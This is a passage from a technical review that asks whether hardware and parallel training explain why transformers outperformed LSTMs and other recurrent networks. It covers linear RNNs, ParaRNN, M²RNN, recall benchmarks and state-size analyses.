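These explanations could also account for a gap that grows with scale. Kaplan and colleagues observed that a transformer learns short-range patterns first and longer-range ones later in training. If extra computation increasingly goes into learning from distant text, where the LSTM is weakest, it would help the transformer more.

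### Whether hardware held the LSTM back

A defender of the hardware explanation can reply that these experiments compare a mature transformer with a neglected LSTM. If a large LSTM takes ten times as long to train, a team with the same chips can run only a tenth as many experiments. It will find worse settings and learn less about how to build larger models. The LSTM would then perform worse at equal computation, but the underlying cause would be its slow training on GPUs.

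Gundlach and colleagues found very little research on how to scale LSTMs, whereas researchers spent years working out how to scale transformers. They accept that extensive tuning at every size might improve the LSTM's scaling. They took most of their LSTM settings from a 2017 study. The dropout it recommended, which randomly switches off parts of a network to prevent overfitting, raised the loss from 5.9 to 6.5 in one test. They caught this problem, but other unsuitable settings may have remained.

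The reply is weaker for small models. The final experiments took three days on eight V100 GPUs, an older NVIDIA chip, so slow hardware doesn't prevent anyone from tuning LSTMs of this size. Better tuning would also have to do more than cut the computation an LSTM needs by a constant factor. If the gap really grows 6.9-fold with every thousandfold increase in the LSTM's computation, an increase of about 3,800-fold would cancel a tenfold improvement. That increase would take about six years at 4.1-fold a year, the growth rate that Gundlach and colleagues cite for notable models.

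To keep up with transformers as computation grows, a recurrent network would need a better scaling exponent than the original LSTM had. That LSTM was clearly not the best possible recurrent design. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that xLSTM, a redesigned version, reaches lower loss than transformers for the same computation. But the redesign changed the recurrence itself, so this result does not show that better tuning would have made the original LSTM competitive.

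## Experiments with attention-free networks designed for parallel training

The redesign of the LSTM changed both how it learns and how it runs on hardware. The version in *xLSTM Scaling Laws* uses only linear recurrences, so a GPU can process a whole training sequence in parallel, as it can with Mamba and other linear RNNs. None of these networks has attention, so they are a good test of whether parallel trainability is all that a universal network needs. If it is, they should match transformers given the same data and computation.

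### The parallel scan

The simplest linear recurrence updates a single number:

hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + bₜ

The network computes the factor aₜ and the new content bₜ from token t, so within a layer it has all the a's and b's before the recurrence starts. Suppose there are four tokens, every a is 0.5, the b's are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the starting state is 0. Computing the states one at a time gives 1, 2.5, 4.25 and 6.125.

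The parallel scan reaches the same states by merging updates before it knows which state they will apply to. Applying token 1 and then token 2 to any state h gives

a₂(a₁h + b₁) + b₂ = (a₂a₁)h + (a₂b₁ + b₂)

This is another update of the same form, so the program can store the combined effect of both tokens as two numbers. With four tokens, the scan takes two rounds:

1. It merges tokens 1 and 2 into the pair (0.25, 2.5) and, at the same time, tokens 3 and 4 into the pair (0.25, 5.5). Since the starting state is 0, h₂ is 2.5.
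2. It applies the merged pair for tokens 3 and 4 to h₂, which gives h₄ = 0.25 × 2.5 + 5.5 = 6.125. At the same time it applies token 3 alone to h₂, which gives h₃ = 4.25.

For 4,096 tokens, 12 rounds replace 4,096 steps. The method works because the updates are associative, meaning that how they are grouped doesn't affect the result. Mishra and colleagues point out that a nonlinear function in the recurrence removes this property. If each step applied a tanh, the combined effect of two tokens would be tanh(a₂·tanh(a₁h + b₁) + b₂), which doesn't reduce to a single tanh, and each further token would make the expression longer.

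### Linear attention in chunks

The scan removes the long chain of steps, but it multiplies individual numbers, so it can't use the matrix units that provide most of a GPU's speed. Linear attention offers a way around this. Its state is a matrix S. For each token it adds the product of a value vector and a key vector, and it reads the state with a query:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ  and  oₜ = Sₜqₜ

The output oₜ expands to the sum of all the values so far, each multiplied by the dot product of its key with the current query. This is ordinary attention without the softmax, so a program can compute it token by token, like an RNN, or compare all pairs of positions at once, like a transformer.

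The chunked form does some of each. The program cuts the sequence into chunks of, say, 64 tokens and does three things for each chunk:

- It multiplies the chunk's queries by the state that the earlier chunks left behind, which covers all the earlier text.
- It compares the chunk's queries with the chunk's own keys, masks later positions, and multiplies the scores by the values.
- It adds the products of the chunk's keys and values to the state and passes the state on.

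Each of these is a matrix multiplication. A sequence of 4,096 tokens now needs 64 state updates in a row instead of 4,096. With keys and values of length 128, processing the sequence takes about 200 million multiplications per head, compared with 4.3 billion for full attention (both counts include multiplications that the mask makes unnecessary).

In practice, the chunked form is much faster than the scan. Mamba uses a scan, while its successor Mamba-2 has a simpler transition that permits the chunked form. In *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*, Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024) found that a Mamba model with 8 billion parameters trained almost three times more slowly than a Mamba-2 model of the same size, so they dropped Mamba from their longest run.

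### An update rule that waited for an algorithm

Plain linear attention can only add to its state. Suppose a text links a certain key, a vector of length 1, first to the value 10 and later to the value 20. Reading the state with that key then returns 30. The delta rule avoids this by reading what the state already returns for the key and writing only the correction:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ(vₜ − Sₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ

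With β set to 1, the network reads 10, adds the missing 10, and gets 20 the next time.

In 2021, Jürgen Schmidhuber's team used this rule in a linear transformer that outperformed ordinary ones. But according to MIT CSAIL's *Transforming transformers*, the original algorithm could not exploit the parallelism of GPUs, so the design, now known as DeltaNet, was hard to train at scale. Because the rule is linear in S, a program can in principle merge its updates. However, each update multiplies the old state by the matrix I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ, and multiplying thousands of full matrices takes a lot of computation.

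In 2024 Songlin Yang, Yoon Kim and colleagues at MIT solved the problem with a decades-old result about Householder matrices, which have nearly this form. A product of many such matrices equals the identity minus a matrix built from a few vectors per token, so the program doesn't have to store the full matrices. Their version was in some cases more than 30 times as fast as the one from 2021. A rule that improved quality had stayed at small scale for three years because nobody knew how to run it efficiently on a GPU. This supports the idea that hardware determines which networks get seriously tested, but not the stronger idea that every network that runs efficiently on GPUs does equally well.

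### Loss and benchmark scores

Until 2024, controlled comparisons of Mamba with transformers used models with fewer than 3 billion parameters. Waleffe and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, then trained both kinds of model with 8 billion parameters on the same data. After 3.5 trillion tokens, Mamba-2 averaged 70.6 percent on five common benchmarks, and the transformer averaged 68.1 percent.

MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, was the exception. With five worked examples in the prompt, Mamba-2 scored 29.2 percent and the transformer 46.3 percent after training on 1.1 trillion tokens. After 3.5 trillion tokens, the scores were 48.7 and 50.1 percent. Waleffe and colleagues also tested the 1.1-trillion-token models without the lettered options in the prompt, measuring the probability of each answer's text instead. The two models then scored within about a point of each other,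 so Mamba-2 did not lack the knowledge. The researchers suspect that it had trouble connecting the right answer to its letter, which requires moving information between positions in the prompt.

Slow training does not explain any of these differences. On 1,024 H100s, a model with 24 Mamba-2 layers and four attention layers reached 29.9 percent utilization, compared with 30.7 percent for the transformer.

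The 2025 study of xLSTM is much larger, with 672 training runs of models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters on 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens. xLSTM had lower loss than transformers at every computation budget. Part of this advantage arises because xLSTM uses less computation to mix information between tokens, which allows a larger network on the same budget. The best models of both kinds had similar loss at the same size. The comparison used sequences of 8,192 tokens, and the advantage should be smaller for shorter ones. xLSTM's developers ran the study with a training recipe they had derived from an earlier xLSTM model, which may have favored their design.

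*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared transformers with Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet, which adds a decay factor to the delta rule. The table gives the average loss on mathematics, code and question answering, in bits per byte of text, for four of the seven model sizes.

| Model | 60M | 190M | 760M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1.155 | 0.950 | 0.747 | 0.682 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 1.080 | 0.895 | 0.722 | 0.677 |
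| Mamba-2 | 1.146 | 0.941 | 0.750 | 0.718 |

Gated DeltaNet was ahead at every size, but its lead over the transformer shrank from 0.075 to 0.005 as the models grew. Models in the same column also differed somewhat in their true parameter counts, so the result at 1 billion parameters is best treated as a tie. Mamba-2 was level with the transformer at the smallest size and clearly behind at the largest. Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet both train in parallel, so the gap between them must have another cause.

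The most closely matched comparison comes from Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*. It comprises 64 training runs of 1.3, 3 and 8 billion parameters on at least a trillion tokens, with learning rates tuned separately for each model. The linear RNNs all had recurrent states of the same size. They were improved versions of Gated DeltaNet and of gated linear attention (linear attention with a decay factor), plus Mamba-2 adjusted to the same layer structure. These are the results at 8 billion parameters:

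| Model | Average of 13 standard benchmarks | Perplexity on WikiText | Questions about a supplied passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 66.9 | 9.60 | 64.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 67.3 | 9.36 | 61.4 |
| Gated linear attention | 67.6 | 9.47 | 61.0 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 68.0 | 9.38 | 61.3 |

On standard benchmarks and perplexity, all three linear RNNs beat the transformer. They lost when the answer was in the prompt.

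Allen-Zhu also added short convolutions that pass information directly between neighboring tokens and increase the parameter count by less than 0.2 percent. With these, gated linear attention scored 68.0 and Gated DeltaNet 68.2, and their training losses became almost identical. The delta rule may therefore have helped mainly by mixing neighboring tokens, which simpler methods can also do.

### Recall

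Average loss can hide a weakness in recall because most tokens don't require recall. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li and Merrill, 2026) measured loss separately for different kinds of token in models with 1 billion parameters. A pure Gated DeltaNet model roughly matched the transformer's average loss. On tokens that completed a five-token sequence from earlier in the text, its loss was 0.10 to 0.20 higher, so it typically gave the correct token a probability 10 to 18 percent lower. It made up for this with lower loss than the transformer on nouns, verbs and other content words that did not repeat earlier text.

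*Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) had found a similar pattern in gated convolutions, another attention-free design that trains in parallel. Recall accounted for 82 percent of the difference in perplexity between these models and transformers. On tokens in ordinary text that required recall, a transformer with 70 million parameters made better predictions than a gated convolution model with 1.4 billion.

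*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) introduced a more natural test, in which the model reads a list of names and phone numbers and must then give one person's number. Waleffe and colleagues ran it on their 8-billion-parameter models. The transformer was almost perfect up to 4,096 tokens, the length of its training sequences, while both Mamba models began to make mistakes beyond about 500. Their wrong answers often had several digits in the right places, so the models had kept an approximate record of the entry. Training Mamba-2 on 3.5 trillion tokens instead of 1.1 trillion nearly closed the gap on MMLU but did not fix these mistakes.

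Allen-Zhu's version has only five facts. The prompt contains the birth years of five people, mixed with unrelated Wikipedia text, and ends with a question about the first person's birth year. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for models with 8 billion parameters, including those with added convolutions.

| Unrelated tokens | Transformers | Linear RNNs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | at least 99.1 | at least 99.1 |
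| 500 | at least 99.5 | 94.9 to 98.2 |
| 2,000 | above 97 | at most 68.2 |
| 4,000 | up to 94.6 | at most 50.2 |

If anything, the setup favored the linear RNNs, because they took two to three times as many optimizer steps on the same number of tokens. Attention did not guarantee success either. With 4,000 unrelated tokens, a plain transformer with 1.3 billion parameters scored 39.8 percent, and adding the convolutions raised its score to 93.1 percent.

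Earlier reports of excellent recall in linear RNNs often relied on a needle-in-a-haystack test, in which a model must find an odd sentence about a "magic number" in ordinary text. Allen-Zhu's linear RNNs all scored at least 99.4 percent on this test at about 500 tokens. The odd sentence stands out, unlike a birth year in the middle of Wikipedia text, so a recurrent network gets a strong cue to store it.

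### How far the size of the state explains the failures

A network with a fixed state can't repeat a text that is too long, and a counting argument shows where the limit lies. The network needs a different state for every possible text. A state of B bits can take 2^B values, and a vocabulary of V tokens allows Vⁿ texts of length n, so

B ≥ n·log₂V

With a vocabulary of 50,000, this is 15.6 bits per token. A transformer avoids the limit because its memory grows with the text. *Repeat After Me* proved that a small transformer can copy strings of exponential length. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) lists this difference from transformers among the main theoretical disadvantages of linear models.

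But linear RNNs that fail at 2,000 tokens are far below the counting limit. A Gated DeltaNet layer in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo Hybrid stores about 553,000 numbers, or 8.8 million bits at 16 bits each, which would be enough for 570,000 tokens with perfect coding. An attention layer with 32 key-value heads stores more than the Gated DeltaNet layer after only 68 tokens, and Merrill and colleagues calculate that it stores 485 times as much after 32,768.

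Interference is a more immediate problem. If two stored unit-length keys have a dot product of 0.1, reading the value of one also returns a tenth of the other's value. Reading without interference requires keys that are orthogonal to one another, and a head with 96-dimensional keys, as in Olmo Hybrid, can hold at most 96 of them. A network that writes something for every token will exceed this limit within a few sentences, so it has to be selective about what it writes.

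Mamba models are bad at selecting which information to store, even when the question comes first. In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) put the question before the phone book, so the model needed only one entry. Accuracy still fell as the phone book grew. Putting the word "target" next to the right entry more than doubled the accuracy of NVIDIA's Mamba-2 model on long phone books. They then removed the label and raised the gates, the values that control how strongly the model writes to its state, for only the digits of the correct number. This made the model's accuracy almost perfect, so the state had enough room for the number.

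Yarden and colleagues traced the failure to gates responding too late in the network. Each gate depends only on how its own layer represents the current token. Without the label, that representation took nearly ten layers to show clearly that an entry was the right one, and the gates took several more layers to respond. By then, many of the layers that should have stored the number had already processed it.

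Allen-Zhu also thinks capacity is probably not the problem in the birth-year test, since five names and years take up very little of the state. A linear RNN has to learn not to overwrite them as it processes later text, whereas a transformer keeps every token automatically. On this view, linear RNNs can learn recall, but slowly, and Allen-Zhu does not rule out that training on 10 trillion tokens would make them reliable at these lengths. Even then, longer texts would still be a problem, because a model that receives the question only after the text has to store more information as the text grows.

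### Convolutions and MLPs

Convolutional layers also train in parallel, but their fixed weights make recall difficult. The weights of a plain convolution depend on distance, not content, while a name may reappear 50 tokens later in one text and 700 tokens later in another. The multiplicative gates in the models that *Zoology* tested only partly solved this problem.

In vision, parallel designs without attention have done much better. MLP-Mixer (Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues, 2021) divides an image into patches and alternates between a small feedforward network that mixes information across patches and another that processes each patch separately. After pretraining on 300 million images, its largest version scored 87.9 percent on ImageNet, a standard test of image classification, compared with 88.6 percent for a large vision transformer. *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (Smith,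 Brock and colleagues, 2023) trained convolutional networks on about 4 billion images, using up to 110,000 TPU core-hours. Their accuracy on ImageNet, up to 90.4 percent, was similar to that of vision transformers trained with comparable amounts of computation.

So for image classification, parallel training with a reasonable architecture is nearly sufficient. The task probably makes this easier, because labeling a photograph doesn't require a network to reproduce an arbitrary detail it saw thousands of tokens earlier.

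### Whether parallel training is sufficient

Attention is not necessary for low average loss on text, since xLSTM and Gated DeltaNet match or beat transformers at up to 7 or 8 billion parameters. But parallel training alone does not explain their results, because Mamba-2 also trains in parallel and fell behind at 1 billion parameters in the Olmo experiments. For average loss, the sufficiency claim holds only if "expressive enough" also means having a good update rule or good mixing between neighboring tokens.

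These results also weaken Gwern's argument that the LSTM's loss was high because it had no direct access to earlier text, since linear RNNs have no such access either. The size of the memory is a more likely factor. An LSTM layer of width 4,096 has a state of 8,192 numbers, while each linear RNN layer in Allen-Zhu's 8-billion-parameter models has about a million, or 128 times as many. Linear RNNs gained this larger memory and parallel training together, so their success does not show which of the two mattered more.

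At the scales tested so far, efficient parallel training has not been enough to match transformers on recall. Linear RNNs reach the same average loss as transformers, but within 2,000 tokens they can no longer reproduce a birth year given earlier in the text. They train about as efficiently as transformers, so a lack of GPU speed can't explain the failure. The gap matters little for a benchmark of general knowledge, but a coding agent constantly relies on recall, for example to reuse the exact name of a function it read several pages earlier.

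## Experiments that make nonlinear recurrent networks fast to train

Linear RNNs became parallel by dropping the nonlinear function from the recurrence, but they also gained a larger memory. A cleaner test of the hardware explanation would be to remove an older network's sequential bottleneck, change nothing else, and see whether it catches up with the transformer. Two recent projects come close: ParaRNN, from Apple, computes a nonlinear recurrence in parallel, while M²RNN keeps the sequential steps but reshapes each one to suit the GPU. Both also changed the network in other ways, which makes their results harder to interpret.

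### Solving for all the states at once

Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *ParaRNN*, treat the hidden states of a whole sequence as the unknowns in one system of equations:

h₁ − f(h₀, x₁) = 0
h₂ − f(h₁, x₂) = 0
…
h_L − f(h_{L−1}, x_L) = 0

Solving these L equations in order is the ordinary sequential computation. But any set of states that satisfies all of them is the right answer, so the program can instead guess all the states and then correct them together.

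Newton's method provides the corrections. From the current guess, the program computes two quantities for every token at once. The residual rₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ) − hₜ measures how far the guess is from satisfying equation t. The Jacobian Jₜ is the slope of f, meaning how much its output changes when hₜ₋₁ changes slightly. If f were a straight line with that slope, the exact corrections δ would obey

δₜ = Jₜδₜ₋₁ + rₜ

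This is a linear recurrence, so the parallel scan can solve it. Because f is nonlinear, the corrected states are still slightly wrong, so the program repeats the procedure. The backward pass needs only one scan because gradients already follow a linear recurrence.

*Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (Gonzalez, 2026), a Stanford dissertation written partly as a guide to these methods, dates the combination of Newton's method and the parallel scan to two papers from 2023. One was an earlier paper by Danieli's team, and the other introduced a method called DEER. Both techniques had existed for at least thirty years. Gonzalez suggests that they were not combined sooner because they belonged to different research communities, and because a Newton iteration was slow before GPUs had thousands of processors.

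### Two iterations by hand

A simple example is the recurrence hₜ = xₜ + hₜ₋₁²/4, with h₀ = 0 and four tokens that all have x = 1. An LSTM uses functions that level off, but a square keeps the arithmetic simple. The slope of hₜ with respect to hₜ₋₁ is hₜ₋₁/2. As in ParaRNN, the first guess for each state is the value it would have if the previous state were zero, so every guess starts at 1.

In the first iteration, the slopes for tokens 2 to 4 are all 0.5. The residual is 0 for token 1 and 1.25 − 1 = 0.25 for each of the others. The corrections for tokens 1 to 4 are therefore 0, 0.25, 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.375, and 0.5 × 0.375 + 0.25 = 0.4375.

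In the second iteration, the first two residuals are zero. The other two are 0.0156 and 0.0352, and the slope for token 4 is now 0.6875. The last two corrections are 0.0156 and 0.6875 × 0.0156 + 0.0352 = 0.0459.

| | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First guess | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After iteration 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.375 | 1.4375 |
| After iteration 2 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.3906 | 1.4834 |
| Exact states | 1 | 1.25 | 1.3906 | 1.4835 |

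Each iteration makes at least one more state exactly right, so L iterations always suffice. But L iterations would take longer than the ordinary computation, so the method is worthwhile only if the later states get close to their correct values much sooner, as h₄ does here. In the networks that Danieli and colleagues trained, three iterations were enough both before and after training, and that number hardly changed for longer sequences. For 2,048 tokens, three scans take 33 rounds instead of 2,048 steps.

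### The changes Apple made to the LSTM

When the state has d entries, each Jacobian is a matrix with d² entries, and the scan has to multiply these matrices together. The larger GRU that Apple trained has four heads per layer, each with 1,024 entries. With full recurrent matrices, one layer's Jacobians for one 2,048-token sequence would contain 8.6 billion numbers, or 17 GB in 16-bit form. Combining two Jacobians would take more than a billion multiplications per head.

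Danieli and colleagues avoided this by making the recurrent matrices diagonal. Each entry of the GRU's state then depends only on its own previous value and the current token, which makes the GRU's Jacobians 1,024 times smaller. In the LSTM, which has two state vectors, the entries interact in pairs. Entries can still mix in the feedforward layers between recurrent layers.

The resulting networks differ from the LSTM and GRU that the transformer replaced. Their recurrence also takes little compute to run one step at a time, since it no longer involves a large matrix multiplication. Danieli and colleagues mention a 2018 LSTM that used a similar structure to reduce the compute per step.

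In the ICLR version of *ParaRNN*, Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that diagonal matrices reduce what the networks can express, but add that the method would also work with other structures if the scan can multiply them efficiently. Even the diagonal versions kept some of the advantage of nonlinearity. With a single layer, both learned to tell whether a string of 100 bits contains an odd number of 1s, while Mamba-2 and a transformer did little better than guessing. This task is equivalent to following two cups, so it is much easier than following five.

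An unrelated model with the same name offers some indirect evidence about how much is lost by splitting up the state. In a simulation described in *ParaRNN* (2026), 64 independent RNNs with two units each mostly recovered the behavior of the ordinary 128-unit RNN that generated the data. The inputs were simple random series, so the result may not carry over to language.

### Results at up to 7 billion parameters

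Apple reports a speedup of up to 665 times over naive sequential execution, measured on sequences of up to 512 tokens. The speedup is larger than the number of steps, so parallelism along the sequence can't account for all of it. The sequential version must have been slow for other reasons too, probably the overhead of starting separate GPU operations at every step. The speedup over a well-optimized sequential program such as FlashRNN would be smaller.

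The time for a whole training step is more informative. At 7 billion parameters, on H100s, it was 520 milliseconds for the transformer, 613 for the GRU variant and 715 for the LSTM variant. The recurrent networks were thus 18 and 38 percent slower. The transformer was also the fastest at the three smaller sizes, by similar margins. Most of the sequential penalty had gone, so the remaining question was how well the networks predicted text. The table shows their perplexities:

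| Parameters | Transformer | LSTM variant | GRU variant | Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400M | 17.00 | 18.40 | 18.56 | 16.49 |
| 1B | 12.90 | 13.11 | 13.20 | 12.26 |
| 2.9B | 10.97 | 10.87 | 10.92 | 10.13 |
| 7B | 9.55 | 9.16 | 9.19 | 8.62 |

The two nonlinear RNNs started behind the transformer and finished ahead of it. When the results are converted to loss, the LSTM variant went from 0.08 worse than the transformer to 0.04 better. Gundlach and colleagues had found the opposite trend, with the LSTM falling further behind as computation grew, but their LSTM had only one layer. Apple's LSTM variant had a modern design with 24 to 32 layers, so its result supports the suspicion that the one-layer baseline exaggerated the LSTM's scaling problem.

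The comparison with the transformer is less convincing than it looks in the table. Besides diagonal matrices, the recurrent models had short convolutions and gated residual layers, both borrowed from Mamba, and the transformer had neither. Allen-Zhu found that short convolutions can help transformers too, at least with recall. The transformer also looks like a weak baseline. At 7 billion parameters its loss was 0.10 higher than Mamba-2's, about four times the gap between Allen-Zhu's 8-billion-parameter models on WikiText. The two gaps were measured on different text, so they are only roughly comparable. Still, a stronger transformer might have erased the LSTM's lead of 0.04.

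The benchmark results are inconclusive. The four 7-billion-parameter models scored between 23.1 and 26.6 percent on MMLU, where guessing gives 25 percent. Results on easier tests were mixed. The GRU variant beat the transformer by 65.9 to 63.0 percent on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, but the LSTM variant lost to it by 57.7 to 61.5 percent on WinoGrande, which tests what pronouns refer to. Danieli and colleagues trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens and tested recall only with single-layer models on artificial sequences of 100 tokens, so the experiment provides no evidence about long texts, where linear RNNs had failed.

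### A matrix in place of a vector

Mishra and colleagues believed that older RNNs predicted text badly mainly because their states were too small, not because the recurrence was nonlinear. It is hard to enlarge the state of an ordinary RNN because its recurrent weights soon become too large to fit in a GPU core's fast memory.

M²RNN, from March 2026, borrows a solution from linear attention. Each head stores a matrix H and updates it in two stages:

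Zₜ = tanh(Hₜ₋₁W + kₜvₜᵀ)
Hₜ = fₜHₜ₋₁ + (1 − fₜ)Zₜ

The product of a key and a value, kₜvₜᵀ, writes new content to the state. W is a learned matrix that mixes the old content, and the tanh makes the recurrence nonlinear. The forget gate fₜ works as in an LSTM, but it is a single number for the whole state matrix. The network produces an output by reading the state with a query, as in linear attention.

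In the models Mishra and colleagues trained, H has 64 rows and 16 columns, so each head stores 1,024 numbers. Each row is multiplied by the same 16 by 16 matrix W, which has 256 weights. A full recurrent matrix for a vector of 1,024 numbers would have more than a million weights.

This shape also suits GPUs. Multiplying H by W is a small matrix multiplication even for one sequence, so filling the GPU's matrix units doesn't require a batch of 16 sequences. Each GPU core can handle one head of one sequence without exchanging data with other cores. The forget gate, unlike an LSTM's, depends only on the current token, so the program can compute all the gates in advance.

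The recurrence still has to process the tokens in order. In benchmarks with 4,096-token sequences, a 7-billion-parameter M²RNN trained at roughly 37 percent of the transformer's speed. Part of the gap comes from software that Mishra and colleagues describe as relatively unoptimized. For example, its backward pass writes every state to main memory and reads it back.

### Was the state too small?

To test their diagnosis, Mishra and colleagues trained four recurrent models of about 410 million parameters, with and without a forget gate and a matrix-valued state. They measured perplexity on WikiText and on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict a passage's last word from its broader context.

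| Model | Numbers in the state | WikiText perplexity | LAMBADA perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector, no forget gate | 1,360 | 33.45 | 302.34 |
| Vector, forget gate | 1,360 | 26.95 | 89.44 |
| Matrix, no forget gate | 86,016 | 26.41 | 48.03 |
| Matrix, forget gate | 86,016 | 22.97 | 33.79 |

Mishra and colleagues conclude that state size affects performance most. On LAMBADA the matrix clearly helps more than the gate, but on WikiText the two help almost equally. LSTMs and GRUs already had gates, so the most relevant comparison is between the second and fourth rows, where the larger state lowers WikiText perplexity by about 4 points.

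A second experiment varied the dimensions of H while keeping the number of parameters fixed. Increasing H from 16 rows to 64, with 16 columns in both cases, made the total state about four times as large. WikiText perplexity fell from 24.24 to 22.97, and average accuracy on six retrieval tests rose from 19.8 to 25.9 percent. Doubling the columns to 32 brought a further small improvement. By the paper's formula, this doesn't change the size of the total state, because the model then has half as many heads, so the further improvement must come from something else. One possibility is a larger W, which mixes more entries at a time.

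With enough memory, the nonlinear recurrence did not hurt performance. Mishra and colleagues also trained their 7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens. M²RNN reached a WikiText perplexity of 13.80, between Mamba-2 at 13.73 and Gated DeltaNet at 13.89, although its state was a third the size of Gated DeltaNet's.

But nonlinear RNNs with a small state didn't always do worse than transformers. In the same experiments, an ordinary GRU trained one step at a time had a worse perplexity than the transformer at 410 million parameters, 25.80 against 23.32. At 7 billion, it was slightly ahead, with 14.80 against 14.94. Apple's GRU variant similarly overtook its transformer, with only 4,096 numbers in each layer's state. Both groups' GRUs stayed behind Mamba-2 at every size. A small state therefore seems to be a better explanation for why nonlinear RNNs trailed linear ones than for why they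 trailed transformers.

Mishra and colleagues' GRU matched a transformer's perplexity with sequential training, at about 2.2 times the cost per token. Apple, by contrast, describes ParaRNN as enabling large-scale RNN training for the first time. The GRU's extra cost is a real handicap but not a prohibitive one, which suggests that parallel training may not have been necessary. However, the 2.2 figure comes from a run on 64 GPUs, and sequential training gets harder to spread across chips as clusters grow.

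### Retrieval and hybrids

Equal perplexity again concealed a large difference in recall. The six retrieval tests ask for facts contained in a supplied text. FDA, one of the six, involves extracting details from regulatory documents. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter models:

| Model | WikiText perplexity | Average of six retrieval tests | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 14.94 | 45.5 | 67.0 |
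| GRU | 14.80 | 25.2 | 5.2 |
| M²RNN | 13.80 | 37.9 | 27.6 |
| Mamba-2 | 13.73 | 41.8 | 33.0 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 13.89 | 42.2 | 32.4 |
| Hybrid with Gated DeltaNet | 13.51 | 51.4 | 67.1 |
| Hybrid with M²RNN | 13.00 | 55.6 | 78.0 |

The larger state made up more than half of the GRU's deficit on average, but much less of it on FDA. The average also overstates how well the recurrent models did against the transformer, because the transformer scored unusually low on one test, SQuAD, with 22.1 percent against M²RNN's 37.9.

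In the hybrids, one layer in eight is an attention layer and the rest are recurrent. Replacing Gated DeltaNet with M²RNN in such a model lowered WikiText perplexity by 0.4 points at 410 million parameters and by 0.5 at 7 billion. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the attention layers handle exact retrieval, which lets the nonlinear layers contribute state tracking. The M²RNN hybrids beat the Mamba-2 hybrids by only 0.06 and 0.1 points at the same two sizes. On the retrieval tests at 7 billion parameters, the M²RNN hybrid averaged 55.6 percent and the Mamba-2 hybrid 55.1 percent.

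Most of the gain came from a single sequential layer. Replacing one recurrent layer of the 40-layer Gated DeltaNet hybrid with an M²RNN layer lowered perplexity from 13.51 to 13.07 and slowed training by no more than 6 percent. The same change raised the model's average on LongBench, a set of tasks with long inputs, from 23.1 to 30.4. In the Mamba-2 hybrid, however, it lowered the LongBench average from 18.8 to 13.1, so a single layer does not reliably help with long texts. The perplexity results still show that a network does not have to be parallel in every layer to train efficiently.

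### When Newton's method pays off

Mishra and colleagues object that, in Newton methods, full Jacobians take too much memory, diagonal ones prevent the entries of the state from mixing, and nobody knows in advance how many iterations a new design will need. Running the recurrence in order may therefore be faster. But they also call the two approaches complementary and suggest that approximations like ParaRNN could speed up M²RNN.

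How well that would work depends on M²RNN's Jacobian. Each of the 64 rows of H affects only its own next value, so the Jacobian reduces to 64 blocks of 16 by 16 numbers per head, which is 16 times the size of the state. For one layer of the 410-million-parameter model, with 84 heads and 4,096 tokens, the Jacobians would still take up about 11 GB per sequence. Merging two of them takes 16 times as many multiplications as an ordinary step, so three iterations would need around 50 times the arithmetic or more. *ParaTTT* (2026), a later paper on another recurrent design, describes a similar choice between M²RNN's sequential passes in both directions and a general Newton step, which needs a Jacobian that grows with the square of the state size.

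The number of iterations is more predictable than Mishra and colleagues imply. Gonzalez links it to the largest Lyapunov exponent, which measures how fast two nearly identical states move apart on average. If the exponent is negative, the states move closer together and the network is stable. For example, if every step halves the difference between two states, an error in the guess shrinks about a thousandfold in ten steps, so early mistakes barely affect later states. Gonzalez proves that for stable networks the number of iterations grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length T. Each iteration takes about log T rounds, so the total is on the order of (log T)² rounds, or 144 for 4,096 tokens if constant factors are ignored. In unstable networks, errors grow from step to step, and convergence is too slow for the method to be useful.

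*Parallel-in-Time Training of Recurrent Neural Networks for Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (2026) shows that the speed of parallel training on chaotic systems, where small differences grow, depends on stabilizing the states during training. With a stabilizing technique, the parallel method was up to 870 times as fast as the sequential one for a system with three variables. If the stabilization is too weak, the number of iterations the parallel method needs can approach the length of the sequence. The GPU also reached its capacity quickly on larger problems.

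The stability condition may not restrict language models much. The products of Jacobians that make Newton's method diverge also make gradients explode, so a network on which the method fails would probably be hard to train sequentially too. However, one result suggests that stability can conflict with learning. Danieli and colleagues limited the size of the recurrent weights in their language models to keep the states from overflowing, which also keeps the Jacobians small. They had to remove the limit for the odd-or-even task because even a looser one prevented the networks from learning the solution.

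### Replication and the training signal

No other group appears to have repeated Apple's 7-billion-parameter runs. Even if the results hold up, an LSTM trained faster with Newton's method can still have trouble learning distant connections. Once the method converges, it gives the same states and gradients as sequential training, so a gradient that would fade to almost nothing over 1,000 steps still does. Because only the speed of training changes, the method is a good test of speed by itself.

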